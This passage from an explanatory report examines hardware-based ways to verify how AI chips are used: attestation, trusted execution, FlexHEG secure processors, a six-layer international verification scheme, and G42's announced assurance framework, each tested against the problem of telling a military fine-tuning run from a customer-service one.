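All of these methods protect the customer's secrets fairly well because they collect so little information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other research that used physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of models, and even to reconstruct users' text from the way certain models divide up their work. A more sensitive future sensor might therefore be able to distinguish military documents from service transcripts, but it would then be reading the customer's documents, which would remove the privacy argument for using a sensor.

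### A signed record of software and data

Attestation of a chip's identity and firmware shows which chip replied and whether its built-in software is genuine. Researchers would like to extend attestation to the job the chip is running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop, envisions signed reports of how much computing, which data and which training techniques a developer used.

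The job would run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that keeps the server's owner from reading or changing what happens there. Nvidia sells a version under the name Confidential Computing. A check on a fine-tuning run might go like this:

1. The regulator and the customer agree on a training program.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and starts it only if the hash matches.
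3. The program computes another hash from the training data as it reads them.
4. The hardware signs a report containing both hashes and the amount of computing used.

The first hash would be identical for the two Singapore customers if they used the same fine-tuning software. The second would differ, so this is the first method that can tell the two runs apart. But a hash is designed to hide a file's contents, so the regulator would learn that the customers used different files, but not which file was about missiles.

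Somebody therefore has to examine the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute, distinguishes two tasks. The first is to confirm that a model came from the data and code its developer declared, and the second is to confirm that the data and code have the required properties. An inspector could do the second task by reading the files, but the customer would lose confidentiality. Alternatively, a separate program inside the protected hardware could read them and report only "permitted" or "not permitted". Scher and Thiergart think that an AI system both sides trust might one day verify complex properties in this way without leaking anything else, though they add that this depends on favourable developments in AI.

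Even a program that read training data perfectly might not be able to tell whether a use is prohibited, because that depends partly on who will use the model and for what, and the dataset doesn't contain that information. A military field-medicine manual could help train a model for ambulance crews. EdgeRunner and the South Korean developers both trained models on American military documents, apparently lawfully. If a laboratory working for the Chinese army fine-tuned a model on the same public documents, the program would produce the same result.

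Testing the finished model would avoid some of this. A regulator could ask the two models to identify radar systems and compare the answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest using protected hardware to confirm that the model under test is the one the developer trained or deployed, without either side revealing its secrets. They also warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage. A test can show that a model is good at recognising radars, but not whether an air force or an air-traffic authority is using it.

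The hardware isn't ready to withstand a determined opponent either. Baker and colleagues say that on-chip features could eventually give the clearest view of what chips do, but that they pose unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. Some existing chips might need replacing. Customers would also have to run their work in the protected mode, so a cloud company would need to require it.

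### Secure processors that enforce rules

A different approach puts a separate secure processor next to the AI chip to watch or control what the chip does. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) is a family of such designs. Scher and Thiergart describe one that could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and decide which other chips the AI chip may connect to. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

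Of the five methods, this one could get closest to the workload, because a processor with access to the chip's memory can read the training text as the chip processes it. With a suitable rule, the processor could in principle stop the military run and leave the customer-service run alone. But the rule would have the same difficulty identifying a run's purpose as a program that reads the dataset, and a mistake would interrupt a lawful customer's work instead of producing a bad report.

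Rules about connections are much easier to write, and they don't require reading anyone's data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and only slow links to the outside. The slow links could still carry answers to users' questions but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train one model, so the limit could seriously hinder a big training run. It would not affect either of the Singapore jobs, which need only eight chips in one server.

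A regulator could also configure the processor to run only jobs it had approved in advance. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete about 64,000 runs of this size in 90 days, or more than 700 a day. The regulator would have to automate nearly all of those approvals, so it would still have to write the rule.

FlexHEG requires more co-operation than the other methods. Chip makers and owners have to let engineers fit the processors, and if two governments rely on them, each must be satisfied that the other has not interfered with the design. It could also expose the most information, since a fault in a device that reads a chip's memory might leak a company's model. Designers hope the device will release only the result of a check.

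In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips, but said that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research before use. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing suitable devices as open problems, along with the software to analyse what the devices record.

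### Six layers under an international agreement

If governments agreed to limit how anyone develops AI, they would need to verify one another's compliance, and no single technology is trustworthy enough. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers:

- security features built into AI chips;
- network taps that intercept data passing between chips, a group in which they include FlexHEG;
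- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with checks on a sample of declared work;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence gathering.

Each layer, once fully developed, is supposed to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that the system still works if one layer fails. Location verification is too narrow to meet that standard, but it would work as part of a layer or as support for several. Its contribution is clearest when compared with the four things that Baker and colleagues want verified.

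| What states need to verify | What location checks contribute |
|---|---|
| Declared work produced the models and outputs as claimed | Nothing direct |
| Declared models, data and code have the required properties | Nothing direct |
| Known data centres have accounted for all their computing | A list of chips whose time needs accounting for |
| Nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips | Evidence that registered chips are still where they should be |

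Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until inspectors had tested it for dangerous abilities. A registry and timed checks would help each side learn which chips the other had and where. Operators would then declare their jobs, and inspectors would re-run a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted. Power meters would help confirm that the declared jobs accounted for most of what the chips had done.

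The inspectors would not need to identify every job. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors could verify 99 per cent of them, the remaining 216,000 chip-hours would allow less than 8 × 10²³ FLOP even at the chips' peak speed, under 1 per cent of the limit. The agreement could tolerate that gap, but the same 216,000 chip-hours would be enough for almost 650 fine-tuning runs like those in Singapore.

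Baker and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately. They restrict their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that states can oversee the most advanced AI without intruding on smaller users. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* similarly argues that the few developers with the largest clusters are both easier to monitor and more worth monitoring than the many start-ups and academics who use the same chips. That priority is sensible for frontier models, the main concern of both works, but a government worried about small military conversions can't adopt the design unchanged.

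The layers that involve people are the exception, because a person can know what a model is for. An engineer who prepared the military documents could give an investigator information that no power meter would detect. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the most readily available layers because they need no new technology, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. A project with thousands of chips needs a large staff, but two or three people might manage a 42-hour run.

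Baker and colleagues warn that more verification could also leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power, and they want several parties to approve any enforcement action. Exporters could benefit, because governments able to check how foreign customers used chips might not have to ban sales to whole countries. Most of the equipment does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect opponents to be able to get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially. Their paper draws on 18 expert interviews but had not been formally peer reviewed when they released it.

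### G42's assurance framework

G42, an AI company backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, has said that it will combine checks on location and use in its own data centres. It announced this "assurance framework" for American AI chips in February 2026 (The National, 2026). Everything known about the design comes from the company.

The framework was still a plan when G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" it. The company says the framework will verify where regulated chips are and who physically controls them, give continuous visibility of their authorised use, and use cryptography for "token-level tracking" of computing across G42's clusters. The chips would sit inside what G42 calls its Regulated Technology Environment, which has staff screening, access controls, logging and separation between users. G42 says it developed this environment with guidance from the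 American and Emirati governments.

G42's system aims to do much more than check location, but G42 doesn't give enough detail to tell whether it would distinguish the two Singapore runs. The announcement doesn't specify whether a "token" is a piece of text or a digital permit. If the system counts pieces of text, a billion military tokens and a billion customer-service tokens produce the same count. If it issues permits for approved jobs, somebody has to decide which jobs to approve and on what evidence. The announcement includes no test results, and because the company would be tracking computing on its own infrastructure, an outside auditor would need a way to check the records.

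Later statements have focused on more familiar controls over where the chips are and who can log in. In July 2026 the United States raised the UAE's export status, and some commentators suggested that G42 would relax its security. Talal Al Kaissi, the head of G42's cloud unit Core42, rejected this, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). He said the company would still implement the Regulated Technology Environment, and described a physical element to prevent diversion and a "logical" one to control access.

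G42 has a strong reason to co-operate with Washington. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that a July rule lets American exporters send G42 and Core42 the most advanced chips without a licence, while most other buyers in the UAE still need one. That status expires in April 2027 unless the two become US companies or the Commerce Department renews its approval. A renewal would be an obvious time for the department to ask what the framework records about each job and who outside G42 can check it.
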